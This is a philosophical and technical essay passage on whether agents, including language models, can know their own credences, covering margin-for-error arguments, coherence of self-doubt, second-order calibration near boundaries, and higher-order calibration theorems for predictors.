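A critic of luminous belief therefore needs to run the argument from gradual change with "she believes that she feels cold" in place of "she feels cold". Srinivasan's repair then requires two premises about the woman's confidence that she has this belief. The first is confidence-safety, applied to the claim that she has the belief. The second is the bridge premise, which says that for each case there is a similar possible case in which she has the same attitude to feeling cold as in the next case, but her confidence that she has the belief is at most slightly lower than in the original case.

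De Rizzo resists by drawing on theories of how people know what they believe. Gareth Evans held that we answer "Do I believe that it's raining?" by considering whether it is raining. Christopher Peacocke holds that judging something to be so can itself justify a person in thinking that they believe it. Crispin Wright suggested in his earlier work that, under ideal conditions, what people take themselves to believe constitutes what they believe. Sydney Shoemaker thought that a belief and the belief that one has it partly share the same basis in the brain. De Rizzo extracts two principles about confidence from these theories. He calls both "Higher-Order Constitutivism" and marks the second with an asterisk, but more descriptive names are easier to keep apart:

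- **Threshold principle:** for some level c, a person's confidence that they believe p is necessarily 1 if their confidence in p is at least c, and 0 otherwise.
- **Matching principle:** a person's confidence that they believe p is necessarily equal to their confidence in p.

Suppose belief requires a confidence of at least 0.70, and the woman's confidence that she feels cold falls from 0.70 to 0.69. The threshold principle then implies that her confidence that she has the belief falls from 1 to 0. The bridge premise requires a possible case in which she has the attitude that goes with 0.69 and is still almost certain that she believes she feels cold. The threshold principle holds necessarily, so no such case is possible, and the bridge premise is false.

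De Rizzo allows the drop to take some time, provided it is so steep that no case falls within it. But whether a case falls within it depends on how finely we divide the morning. As Berker notes about continuous changes in general, if neighbouring milliseconds differ too much, we can use microseconds or nanoseconds instead, and eventually each case will differ only slightly from the next. A steep drop therefore doesn't defeat the argument on its own. De Rizzo needs either an instantaneous drop or a reason to reject confidence-safety.

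The matching principle supplies a reason of that kind. It is consistent with the bridge premise, since the woman's confidence that she has the belief falls only from 0.70 to 0.69. At 0.69 she no longer has the belief, so confidence-safety implies that she didn't know she had it at 0.70. De Rizzo replies that knowledge needs a safety condition only because people discriminate poorly between similar cases. If someone's confidence that she has a belief always equals her confidence in what she believes, she discriminates perfectly, so the condition serves no purpose in her case.

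De Rizzo illustrates this with a thermometer in a slowly warming liquid and a second device that registers the thermometer's reading. When the thermometer reads 20 degrees, the device shows 20, and when the thermometer reads 21 a moment later, the device shows 21. He holds that the device knew the first reading, even though the reading changed straight afterwards, because the device would have shown any other reading equally well.

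The example is a good objection to margin for error, since what the device registers in one case is false in the next, but it doesn't count against confidence-safety. That condition concerns similar cases in which a slightly lower confidence in the same claim persists, and once the thermometer reads 21, the device gives no support to 20. De Rizzo nearly concedes this in a note, where he says that the device is never less than fully confident and that the example could therefore fit either principle. A better test would be a lamp that signals "at least 20 degrees" and glows almost as brightly at 19.9 as at 20. Berker and Srinivasan would disagree about such a lamp just as they did about Henrietta.

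De Rizzo argues that people conform to one principle or the other, citing experiments in which people classify something they see and then judge whether they got it right. How well people discriminate correlates with how well they monitor their own performance. He calls this support indirect and defeasible. It is even weaker for present purposes, because a noisy, gradual relation between confidence and beliefs about it would also produce a correlation, and both principles rule out such a relation.

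### From belief to credence

Neither principle, as stated, applies to credences, because both are about confidence in Williamson's sense. Billy, who bought the lottery ticket, has a credence of 0.99 that the ball will be red but almost no confidence that it will be. The threshold principle correctly implies that he has no confidence that he believes the ball will be red. But he ought to be very confident that his credence is at least 0.8, and his near-zero confidence that the ball will be red can't explain why.

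The matching principle also fails under a simple substitution, which would make the gardener's confidence that her credence in rain is at least 0.8 equal to her credence in rain. If her credence were 0.30, she would be 30% confident that it was at least 0.8, although it plainly isn't. A sensible alternative is that her estimate of her credence equals her credence, as the device's display equals the thermometer's reading.

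A threshold principle for credences would say that her confidence that her credence is at least 0.8 is 1 when it is and 0 when it isn't. The two principles describe different patterns for belief, but if the threshold principle for credences held at every value, she would be certain of her exact credence, and her estimate would match it.

The theories of self-knowledge give less support here than they did for belief. The gardener can find out whether she believes it will rain by considering whether it will, and answering "yes" more or less settles that she believes it. To find out her credence in the same way, she would consider how likely rain is. But this tells her what she thinks the evidence supports, which may not fit how she bets. She might judge that the evidence supports 0.8 and still refuse bets that anyone with a credence above 0.7 would take. The method is exact only if her judgement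 fixes her credence, as it does for the statistician who adopts the figure from her simulations. De Rizzo's defence therefore extends to agents that compute their credences and then use the result, but it needs a further argument for anyone else.

### Confidence as the chance of relying on something

Goldstein and Waxman reject confidence-safety too, but they think luminosity fails regardless. Berker and other defenders of luminosity take perfectly reliable confidence to rise and fall exactly with the feeling of cold, while Srinivasan takes it to be 1 when the person feels cold and 0 when she doesn't. Goldstein and Waxman define confidence as the chance of relying on a claim in nearby situations, and they think both views overlook this. A perfectly reliable person relies on a claim in exactly those nearby situations where it is true, so her confidence equals the chance that the claim is true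 in nearby situations.

They work this out for feeling cold, but the same calculation applies to a credence. Let x be the agent's credence and t the boundary, and suppose that the nearby situations are those in which the credence is within d of x, all equally likely. The ideal confidence that the credence is at least t is then

(x + d − t) / 2d

when x is within d of t. It is 1 for higher credences and 0 for lower ones. Take a boundary of 0.8 and a d of 0.02. At a credence of 0.82 the ideal confidence is 1, at 0.80 it is 0.5, and at 0.79 it is 0.25.

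On this view, knowledge requires high confidence. If it requires confidence above 0.8, the agent knows that her credence is at least 0.8 only when that credence is above 0.812. When her credence is between 0.8 and 0.812, the claim is true but she doesn't know it, even if she is perfectly reliable. The argument doesn't use a safety principle. In this model, luminosity fails whenever the confidence required for knowledge is greater than one half.

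Confidence-safety fails for a different reason. When the agent's credence is 0.799, her confidence that it is at least 0.8 is 0.475, although the claim is false. Srinivasan would call that confidence misplaced, but Goldstein and Waxman would not, because the claim is true in every nearby situation where the agent relies on it. Suppose that knowledge required a confidence of only 0.52. At a credence of 0.801, the agent's confidence in the claim would be 0.525, so she would know it. At 0.799, where the claim is false, her confidence is only 0.05 lower. If confidences 0.05 apart count as similar, this violates confidence-safety. If knowledge instead required a confidence of 0.8, confidence-safety would hold unless confidences about 0.3 apart counted as similar. Goldstein and Waxman think it incredible that a general law about knowledge should depend on such settings having the right values for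 every mental state.

Goldstein and Waxman's own argument also depends on which situations count as nearby. At 0.805 the ideal agent relies on a truth and wouldn't rely on it in any situation where it was false. She fails to know it only because her confidence is an average that includes situations where her credence is lower. If only repetitions at the same credence counted as nearby, her confidence would be 1 whenever the claim was true, and luminosity would hold. Goldstein and Waxman allow a choice of this sort for God, for whom each possible world might count as near only to itself. For a model, the choice is whether to count fresh samples from one prompt or paraphrases of it.

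A defender of luminosity might also say that the agent is at least in a position to know, since she could become more confident. The reply is that she would then gain knowledge by becoming less reliable, which is hard to accept. Goldstein and Waxman suggest only briefly that their theory could cover credences directly, since a credence of one half might come in degrees, depending on how firmly a person is disposed to accept the corresponding odds.

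### What survives without luminosity

Merlo argues in *Privileged access without luminosity* that the failure of luminosity wouldn't rule out privileged access to our own minds, as many philosophers have thought it would. He divides privileged access into authority, which means that our beliefs about our own states are sound, and availability, which means that our states are there for us to know about.

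Williamson's argument doesn't rule out authority about one's own states. It shows that at some moment the woman feels cold and isn't in a position to know it, but she may have no belief about it then. A careful person would probably suspend judgement, and a model could do the same. If its estimate of its credence is never off by more than 0.02, and it chooses between "likely" and "highly likely" only when the estimate is at least 0.02 from the boundary, it never writes a false label, though it sometimes writes none. So the argument doesn't imply that statements about one's own confidence must be false near a boundary.

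Williamson's argument threatens only one of two kinds of availability. Availability is rigid if there are particular states that we can know about whenever we are in them, and flexible if in every situation we can know about some of our states, though not always the same ones. Merlo gives up rigid availability and the idea that we can always know our states in their finest detail. With a margin of 0.02, an agent whose credence is 0.805 can know that it lies between 0.78 and 0.83, though not that it is at least 0.8. If her credence were 0.78, she could know that it lies in a different range. A model that states a range around its estimate can shift the range in the same way, but a model that must choose between "likely" and "highly likely" cannot, because it has no label centred on the boundary between them.

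Berker also points out that even if a person just above the boundary can't know that she feels cold, she may be justified in believing it. Justified beliefs can be false, so justification can't require safety from error, and no parallel argument applies to it. A label that a model applies at 0.801 may therefore be true and well supported even where it isn't knowledge.

An engineer might object that there was never a puzzle about models. The puzzle concerns a buffer zone, a range just above a boundary where a state obtains but its owner can't know that it does. Nobody can say how wide that range is for the woman, but for a model, someone can record the credence and the report in 10,000 cases and find, say, that they differ by at most 0.02 in 99% of them. The engineer would see this as ordinary measurement error rather than a discovery about the limits of knowledge, just as a kitchen scale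 accurate to 2 grams can't settle whether a 101-gram portion weighs at least 100 grams.

The objection seems right for anyone who uses the reports. The measurement gives the width of the strip, which Williamson's argument doesn't specify, and if the measured error is zero, the argument's premises are probably false of that model. But the measurement doesn't let the model know in each case whether it is inside the strip. If the model can know that its credence is at least 0.8 only when its credence is 0.82 or higher, then to know that it knows this, it must estimate whether its credence has reached 0.82. That estimate has the same error, so the model can know that it knows only from 0.84 upward. Errors may also be larger near a particular boundary than the overall error rate suggests, so the engineer would have to measure there.

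### What the replies predict about a model

The replies suggest an experiment in which a researcher moves one candidate for a model's credence across 0.8 in small steps and records what the model writes at each step. The table shows three possible results. The figures for the gradual relation are invented.

| Relation | Who would expect it | Credence 0.81 | Credence 0.80 | Credence 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
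| Exact copy | De Rizzo, if the matching principle extends to credence | States 0.81 | States 0.80 | States 0.79 |
| Sharp step | De Rizzo, if the threshold principle does | "At least 0.8" in 100 runs of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Gradual and noisy | Srinivasan | "At least 0.8" in 64 runs of 100 | 60 of 100 | 56 of 100 |

If the model computes its report from the credence and adds nothing, we should expect the report to match the credence exactly. The match would have to persist when the researcher changes the credence without changing the question. Otherwise, the report and the credence may only share a cause, such as how familiar the question looks.

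Berker's reply is compatible with more than one of these results. It requires the model to stop giving the label where the credence leaves the band, but the model's support for the label need not drop sharply there, because a program that always picks the likelier label can be right every time without such a drop. Barz's reply has no implications for labels, since it covers only reports that contain the state itself. On Merlo's view, a gradual and noisy relation is not a serious problem, because errors about fixed bands should disappear once the model can choose a range wide enough for its own imprecision.

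Goldstein and Waxman's theory shows that a researcher could easily misread the result. Suppose that a model always writes "at least 0.8" when that is true and never when it is false, and that rewording the question shifts its credence by up to 0.02 either way. A researcher who groups the wordings by question and averages the reports will see the share with that label fall smoothly, from all of them at an average credence of 0.82 to almost none at 0.78. A model that made random errors in its reports could produce the same pattern, although every report here is correct. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to measure the credence separately for each wording.

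## Whether second-order calibration must fail near a boundary

A model that can't tell whether its credence is 0.81 or 0.79 can give a probability, such as 75%, that its credence is at least 0.8, instead of choosing between "likely" and "highly likely". This probability is a second-order credence. An agent is second-order calibrated if, when it gives probability q to its credence lying in some band, the credence lies in that band a fraction q of the time.

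Williamson's argument implies that an agent who estimates its credence can't always know which band it is in. But its second-order credences needn't be miscalibrated near the boundary, as a small numerical example shows. The example requires an agent that is unsure of its own credences, and many philosophers have held that a rational agent can't be unsure of them.

### Whether coherence requires knowing one's own credences

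The usual argument is that an agent who doesn't know its own credences is incoherent, since it would accept a set of bets that was certain to lose it money. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, examines this argument and takes knowing one's credences to amount to two conditions:

- **Confidence:** for any value x, the agent is either certain that its credence in q is x or certain that it isn't.
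- **Accuracy:** if the agent is certain that its credence in q is x, then its credence in q is x.

Suppose the gardener's credence in rain is 0.8, but she is only 0.9 confident that it is. She will then consider 90 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if her credence in rain is 0.8. If she sells one at that price, she has to pay out $1 and loses 10 cents. Since her credence really is 0.8, the loss can look unavoidable.

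Roush compares this to a coin that has already landed heads under a cup. Anyone who isn't certain of heads would lose money on a similar ticket, but only because they don't know how the coin landed. Incoherence requires a loss in every relevant possibility, and the gardener's credence could have been something other than 0.8, in which case she would have kept the 90 cents. A defender of the argument might say that we always hold an agent's credences fixed when we assess her bets. Roush answers that we do so because those credences determine which bets she accepts. The gardener's second-order credence of 0.9 determines the price she accepts for this ticket, so we should hold that credence fixed instead.

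A more indirect argument goes through a principle that David Christensen named Self-Respect:

P(q | P(q) = x) = x

In words, one's credence in q, given that one's credence in q is x, should be x. If the gardener supposes that her credence in rain is 0.8, she should be 0.8 confident of rain under that supposition. The principle is not a tautology, because it constrains what she thinks under a supposition about herself that may be false. It also implies Accuracy, because if she is certain that her credence is 0.8, supposing so changes nothing in what she thinks, and her credence must actually be 0.8.

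The case for Self-Respect is again a betting argument. Suppose the gardener violates it by being 0.8 confident of rain on the supposition that her credence in rain is 0.6, and she gives that supposition a probability of 0.5. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if it rains, and promises a refund if her credence turns out not to be 0.6. If it is 0.6, he buys the ticket back for 60 cents, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. He also sells her, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if her credence is 0.6. In total, she loses 15 cents if her credence is 0.6 and 5 cents if it isn't.

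Roush accepts that having two prices for the same ticket is ruinous but denies that Self-Respect is the only way to avoid it. An agent could treat the bare fact that she has a certain credence in q as irrelevant to q:

P(q | P(q) = x) = P(q)

The right-hand side is whatever her credence in q actually is. Roush calls this principle No Gratuitous Interference. Suppose the gardener's credence in rain is 0.7 but she is certain that it is 0.9. Self-Respect would commit her to a price of 90 cents, while her actual credence commits her to 70. Under Roush's principle, both prices are 70 cents. She is badly wrong about her own credence, but no bookmaker can be sure of profiting from the error. So coherence requires neither Accuracy nor Confidence.

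Roush restricts the principle to agents who have no other opinions about probabilities that would make their credence relevant to q. This excludes anyone with a view of their own track record. If the gardener knows that it rains on only 60% of the days when her credence in rain is 0.8, learning that her credence is 0.8 should move it to 0.6. Neither principle gives that answer, so Roush has a separate rule for such cases, under which agents should adopt the objective probability of q given that their credence in q is x. Roush's *Second Guessing* had already set out a general framework for using evidence about one's own reliability, which also drops the requirement that people know their beliefs perfectly.

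Doubt about one's own credences can be useful. In Roush's example, someone is choosing between job candidates and may be biased against women without knowing it. She takes no precautions if she is certain that she isn't biased, but if she is unsure, she hides the applicants' names, which has some drawbacks. Roush gives illustrative payoffs for hiring well and for being right about oneself. If we add the two, certainty is worth 4 and doubt 1 when she is unbiased, while certainty is worth −3 and doubt 3 when she is biased. Doubt avoids the worst outcome, and with these figures it is the better policy if the chance that she is biased is more than one third.

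### Certainty about what one should believe

Self-Respect leaves less room for doubt than it seems to. Suppose the gardener assigns probability 1/4 to her credence in rain being 0.75, 1/2 to its being 0.80 and 1/4 to its being 0.85. The average is 0.80, so if that is her actual credence, she satisfies the principle for rain.

Now let m be the proposition that her credence in rain is 0.80. Her credence in m is 0.5. If her credence in rain were 0.75, the lowest value she considers, the average could equal 0.75 only if she were certain that her credence was 0.75, so her credence in m would be 0. The same goes for 0.85. So if she obeys the principle in all three cases, her credence in m is 0.5 only when m is true. Given that her credence in m is 0.5, m therefore has probability 1, but Self-Respect requires a probability of 0.5. To satisfy the principle for propositions about her own credences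 as well as for rain, she has to be certain what her credence in rain is.

Adam Elga proved a similar result about the credences a person should have, which is central to Skipper's argument in *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*. If someone is evenly split on whether the rational credence in q is 0.6 or 0.8, it seems reasonable for them to settle on 0.7. In general, a person's credence should equal the value they expect the rational credence to have. Otherwise they show at least a mild form of epistemic akrasia, which means believing something against their own view of what they should believe.

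Elga's proof shows that nobody can follow this advice while unsure which credences are rational. Let π be a complete set of credences that might be the rational ones. On the supposition that π is rational, one should adopt π, including its credence in the proposition "π is rational". That proposition has probability 1 on this supposition, so π must give it probability 1. Rational credences therefore give probability 1 to their own rationality, and Skipper concludes that rational people are certain of what they should believe.

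Such certainty looks dogmatic. Skipper's character Miss Modest has good evidence that she is more intelligent than average, but then reads that most people overrate themselves. If she were already certain that her confidence was rational, she could dismiss the research as misleading in her own case. Skipper replies that Miss Modest can be certain what her total evidence supports while being unsure what her original evidence supports. She might at first be evenly split on whether the original evidence supports a credence of 0.8 or 0.9, and so adopt 0.85. After reading the research, she might be evenly split between 0.2 and 0.3, and so drop to 0.25.

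But Miss Modest could also doubt how well she has judged the research, and then how well she has judged that doubt. Skipper needs this process to settle on a value she can be certain of. He calls this the Convergence Conjecture and has no independent defence of it. He also sets aside Williamson-style objections to the idea that people always have access to what rationality requires of them.

Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, hold that people should usually be unsure which credences are rational. People can know something without knowing that they know it, so they can be unsure what their evidence is. They can also be unsure how much weight to give a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data. Hedden and Dorst also cast doubt on Skipper's separation of the two kinds of evidence. Wood shavings on the floor of Roger's office are some evidence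 that he carves wood there. If we learn that he does, we should become more confident that the shavings strongly supported this all along. The same fact is evidence about both the carving and our earlier evidence for it. Skipper allows that one piece of evidence can play both roles, but his account still requires a definite answer to what the original evidence supports by itself. Hedden and Dorst seem to have the better case, since they don't need an unproved conjecture about endless doubts.

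Even if Skipper is right, people can be certain what their credences should be without knowing what their credences are. The example of the gardener's three possible credences is a more direct threat because it concerns her actual credences. It relies on a single set of credences that covers both rain and the credences themselves. Roush mentions an alternative, which uses one probability function for credences about the world and another for opinions about those credences. Mistakes about oneself would then be no more incoherent than mistakes about another person. Roush avoids this approach for people, to make the case for incoherence as strong as possible. But it suits language models if nothing links a model's credence to its credence about that credence, as on Hofweber and colleagues' definition. Such a model can be unsure of its own credence without being incoherent.

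### Doubts about doubts

Doubts about a credence might still reduce it to nothing, even if they are coherent. David Hume argued in the *Treatise of Human Nature* that we should doubt every judgement of probability, that each doubt lowers the original probability, and that endless doubts would reduce it to nothing. *Knowledge of One's Own Credences* (Parent 2025) states a version of this argument for credences. If someone has a credence of 0.95 in p but is less than certain that she does, a standard rule seems to require her credence in p to fall below 0.95. Third-order and fourth-order doubts would then reduce it further. If each doubt multiplied it by 0.95, ten doubts would reduce it to 0.57.

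Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, trace the problem to the multiplication. Their character Maurice adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. Let A be the claim that this is the right total, and B the claim that A has a probability of at least 3/4. Maurice isn't certain of B. The probability of A is then

P(A) = P(A | B) P(B) + P(A | not-B) P(not-B).

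Multiplying doubts together leaves out the second term, which covers the possibility that Maurice's total is right even though he is less reliable than he thinks. For instance, two of his mistakes could have cancelled out.

Suppose each claim in the series has a probability of 0.9 if the next claim up is true and 0.5 if it is false. If Maurice is certain of B, his credence in A is 0.9. If he doubts B but is certain of the claim above it, his credence in A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86. One more level of doubt gives 0.844, and an endless series gives 5/6, or about 0.833. Each new doubt changes his credence by only 0.4 times as much as the one before. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3 instead, and the last claim in the chain has a probability of 0.5, the values rise from 0.55 to 0.575 and so on towards 0.6. In both series, the effect of further doubts shrinks towards zero and the credence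 approaches a value well above zero. *A Consistent Set of Infinite-Order Probabilities*, by Atkinson and Peijnenburg, uses a model based on machines that make coins to show that an endless series of this kind is also consistent.

The person in Parent's example is unsure how confident she is, whereas Maurice doubts only whether his confidence is right. The missing term matters at least as much for her. If her credence isn't 0.95, it is some other number, perhaps 0.94 or 0.96. If she thinks errors in either direction are equally likely, her estimate still averages 0.95 and does not erode.

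Parent looks for a way to stop the series at the second level. He argues that it is a psychological law that someone who says "The probability of p is n" by reflex is expressing her own judgement. If she is rational, her credence matches the probability she judges p to have, so hearing herself gives her a reason to be certain that her credence is n. He presents this as a partial solution. It would be hard to extend to a language model, because chance partly determines which number a model states, so no comparable law connects the number to a judgement. Certainty is unnecessary anyway, because under the correct formula a high credence can coexist with doubts at every level.

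### An agent with an inexact reading

An agent can have coherent credences while being unsure what they are. Suppose an agent's credences over a large set of questions are spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, with a boundary at 0.8 between a lower and an upper band. The agent can't observe its credence in an answer directly. It gets a reading that may be off by up to 0.02 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely.

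If the reading is 0.81, the credence is somewhere between 0.79 and 0.83. Three quarters of that range lies above 0.8, so the chance that the credence is in the upper band is 75%. For any reading r between 0.78 and 0.82, the chance is

(r − 0.78) / 0.04,

which gives 50% at 0.80 and 100% at 0.82. For higher readings it stays at 100%, and below 0.78 it is zero. Goldstein and Waxman's theory gave the same formula for ideal confidence, with the credence itself in place of the reading.

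If the agent reports these chances, its second-order calibration is perfect, even near the boundary. Its credence is in the upper band in 75% of the cases in which it reports 75%. Yet in a fifth of all cases the reading falls between 0.78 and 0.82, and the agent can't know which band its credence is in because credences on both sides of the boundary fit the reading. If its credence is 0.805 and its reading is 0.79, it gives a probability of only 25% to its credence being in the upper band, even though it is. The report is still calibrated, because the credence is in the upper band in a quarter of the cases with this reading.

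Calibration compares cases in which the agent gave the same report, so a researcher who sorts them by true credence instead could easily mistake the agent for a badly underconfident one. When the credence is exactly 0.80, the agent's reports average 50%, and when it is 0.81, they average about 72%, although its credence is in the upper band in all of these cases. Sorting by the true answer would make any imperfect forecaster look underconfident about things that turned out to be true.

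Now make the agent state a band outright, choosing "upper band" for readings of 0.80 or more. In 10,000 cases it will say this about 5,000 times:

| Reading | Times it says "upper band" | Times it is right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.82 | 1,000 | 750 | 75% |
| Above 0.82 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| All | 5,000 | 4,750 | 95% |

The readings are as informative as before, but the agent can no longer express how sure it is, so it reports a reading of 0.801 in the same words as one of 0.88.

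Williamson's argument concerns what an agent can know in a single case. Calibration is measured over many cases, and it allows the agent to be unsure in any of them, as long as its probabilities match the actual frequencies. A failure of luminosity therefore doesn't entail a failure of second-order calibration. Calibration doesn't entail knowledge either, since an agent that ignored its readings and always gave the upper band a probability of 50% would be perfectly calibrated on these questions without ever knowing its band.

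### When calibration does fail

Calibration can still fail near a boundary, and forced labels are the simplest case. Suppose the agent, or a developer describing it, attaches a confidence of 95% to every "upper band" label. Exactly 95% of all 5,000 labels are correct, but only 75% of those given at readings from 0.80 to 0.82 are. The 95% figure is wrong for almost every individual reading, and it is too high for a user whose questions mostly fall near the boundary.

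An agent that reports probabilities can also go wrong, either because it misjudges its own errors or because the questions change. In the table below, the agent always reports the chances that were right for the original set-up. The other columns give the true chance that its credence is in the upper band under three changes. In one, its readings can be off by up to 0.04 instead of 0.02. In another, the errors have the original spread, but the readings are 0.01 too high on average. In the last, the readings are as accurate as before, but the agent faces a new kind of question on which credences just below 0.8 are three times as common as credences just above it.

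| Reading | Agent reports | Errors twice as large | Readings 0.01 too high | New kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 25% | 37.5% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.81 | 75% | 62.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.82 | 100% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

If the errors are larger than the agent assumes, its reports are too extreme in both directions. When it claims certainty at 0.82, it is wrong a quarter of the time. If the readings are too high, it overestimates its credence near the boundary, but its average error over all questions might be too small to notice, because a few hundredths matter little when the credence is 0.72 or 0.88.

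The change of question is harder to guard against, because the agent's access to its own states hasn't become worse. A reading of 0.81 is still compatible with credences from 0.79 to 0.83. But credences between 0.79 and 0.80 are now three times as common as before relative to those above, so they account for half of such readings instead of a quarter. A model could therefore be second-order calibrated on film questions and overestimate its confidence on medical ones, even though it reads its own credences equally well on both. To stay calibrated, it would have to know how its credences are distributed on the new questions as well as how accurate its readings are.

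Philosophers are familiar with the idea of treating oneself as an instrument with a known error. *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists matching confidence to reliability as one of four approaches to doubt about one's own judgement. These failures show that the relevant measure is an agent's reliability on a particular range of questions, and that an accurate figure for one range can be misleading on another.

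### The reading is a state too

The example assumed that the agent responds to its reading without error. But the agent may be unable to detect whether its reading is at least 0.82. If its beliefs about its readings are inexact, the margin-for-error argument applies to having a reading of at least 0.82 just as it did to having a credence of at least 0.8.

Suppose the agent estimates its reading, and the estimate can also be off by up to 0.02 either way, independently of the error in the reading. When the estimate is 0.82, the credence could be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.86, with values near the middle more likely. The chance that it is in the upper band is then 87.5%. When the estimate is 0.81, the chance is about 72%. Certainty requires an estimate of at least 0.84, and the share of cases in which the agent can't be certain of its band doubles from 20% to 40%. At an estimate of 0.82, an agent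 that overlooks the extra error will claim certainty and be wrong in one case out of eight, while an agent that allows for it will report 87.5% and be perfectly calibrated again.

We could add an estimate of the estimate, and so on. Whether this does harm depends on the size of the errors. If each error is half as large as the one before, they add up to at most 0.04, and the agent can always be certain once its last estimate reaches 0.84. If all the errors are equally large, the estimates eventually contain almost no information about the credence, and the calibrated report drifts towards 50% whatever the last estimate is. Maurice's doubts faded because of the probabilities linking one level to the next, but an agent's errors about its own readings need not shrink in the same way.

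No actual agent makes an endless series of estimates, though. At some point a state of the agent produces the report directly, and calibration doesn't require the agent to know what that state is. If a reading of 0.81 reliably produces the words "75% likely to be in the upper band", those words are calibrated even if the agent has no opinion about its reading. The agent would need to know the reading and the size of its errors only to know that 75% was the right figure. A developer could choose the figure instead, by recording a model's readings and credences over many questions and counting how often the credence was in the upper band for each reading.

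## Theorems on calibrated predictions of probabilities

A developer who counts how often a model's credence fell in a certain band can look up the credence each time, but nobody can look up the true probability that it will rain tomorrow or that a patient will need surgery. Machine learning has a theory of predictors that are unsure of such probabilities, and its central notion is higher-order calibration. The theorems are about uncertainty about the world, but they are easy to mistake for results about self-knowledge because some papers call a version of higher-order calibration "second-order calibration". A model could know that its own credence is exactly 0.5 and have no idea whether the true probability is 0.5 or far from it.

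### Chance and ignorance

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast. Suppose the model gives 50% for a large set of scans. This prediction is calibrated if the scans are all ambiguous and each patient has an even chance of needing a cast. It is also calibrated if half the patients clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, but the model can't tell them apart.

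A higher-order predictor outputs a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. For the ambiguous scans it should put all its weight on 0.5, and for the clear ones it should put half on 0 and half on 1. Let f\*(x) be the true probability for scan x, f(x) the distribution that the predictor outputs, and [x] the set of all scans that get the same output as x. The predictor is higher-order calibrated if, for every x,

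f(x) = the distribution of the true probabilities f\*(x′) over all scans x′ in [x].

The definition assumes that every case has a true probability, but nothing about how that probability depends on the scan.

With such a predictor, total uncertainty can be split into a part due to chance, which the literature calls aleatoric, and a part due to ignorance, called epistemic. The usual measure is entropy, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which with logarithms to base 2 is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. If m is the mean of the predicted distribution, then

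H(m) = average of H(p) + (H(m) − average of H(p)).

The average of H(p) is the share due to chance, and the bracket is the share due to ignorance. Anyone can calculate both for any higher-order predictor, but they may not reflect the true probabilities. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that if the predictor is higher-order calibrated, the share due to chance equals the true average over all cases with the same output, and the share due to ignorance measures how far the true probabilities of those cases spread around their mean.

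The table adds a set of "leaning" scans to the ambiguous and clear ones. All three sets have a mean of 0.5.

| Scans | True probabilities | Chance (bits) | Ignorance (bits) | Variance | Two independent labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | All 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Leaning | Half 0.2, half 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 68% |
| Clear | Half 0, half 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 100% |

The guarantee covers averages over a set of cases, so a particular scan can be more or less ambiguous than the average. Correctly estimating the uncertainty due to chance isn't enough for higher-order calibration. Suppose a predictor gives a 100% chance of needing a cast to every patient who clearly doesn't need one, and a 0% chance to every patient who clearly does. It correctly estimates the uncertainty due to chance as zero, but it is wrong about every patient. Entropy doesn't reveal the error because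 it is zero at both probabilities. Ahdritz and colleagues show that a predictor is higher-order calibrated exactly when its estimate of the uncertainty due to chance is correct under every concave measure of uncertainty, including asymmetric ones.

### What single outcomes cannot show

If each scan has one label, half the labels in each of the table's three rows will be "cast". More scans don't help, because a predictor that can't separate the scans within a set still gets the same even mixture of labels.

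A cleverer training objective can't get round this. Suppose a developer gives a predictor the penalty L(R, y) when it outputs the distribution R and the outcome is y. If the true probabilities have mean m, the expected penalty is

m L(R, 1) + (1 − m) L(R, 0).

The spread of the true probabilities doesn't appear in this formula, so every output has the same expected penalty on ambiguous scans as on clear ones. If "all at 0.5" were the single best output for ambiguous scans, it would also be the best for clear scans, where it is false. So no loss of this kind, which scores one outcome per question, can make an honest report of the spread the best policy in general. Standard losses do still reward predictors for reporting the mean honestly.

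Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman studied such losses in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023). In *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues cite their work to explain a fault in evidential deep learning, a method that trains a network on ordinary labels to output a distribution over probabilities. In a small demonstration, the method reported high uncertainty in a region where it fitted the data well. An ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose disagreement is used to measure ignorance, had the opposite fault. With plenty of data, its members agreed on a wrong answer, so the ensemble reported little uncertainty.

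Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proves an impossibility theorem that also concerns what single outcomes can reveal. Hoarau calls a predictor epistemically calibrated if, among all cases for which it outputs the same distribution, the outcome occurs as often as the mean of that distribution implies. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a model outputs a narrow distribution with mean 0.5 for half its cases and a wide one with the same mean for the rest, and the outcome occurs in 70% of the narrow cases and 30% of the wide ones. The outcome occurs in half of all cases, so the means are calibrated, but the model isn't epistemically calibrated. The theorem is that if a predictor of yes-or-no outcomes is epistemically calibrated, the spread of its output gives no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives.

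The theorem doesn't rule out higher-order calibration. A higher-order calibrated predictor has the right mean for every output, so it is also epistemically calibrated, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, a predictor that outputs "half at 0, half at 1" for ambiguous scans is epistemically calibrated, since half of those patients do need a cast, but its spread is entirely wrong.

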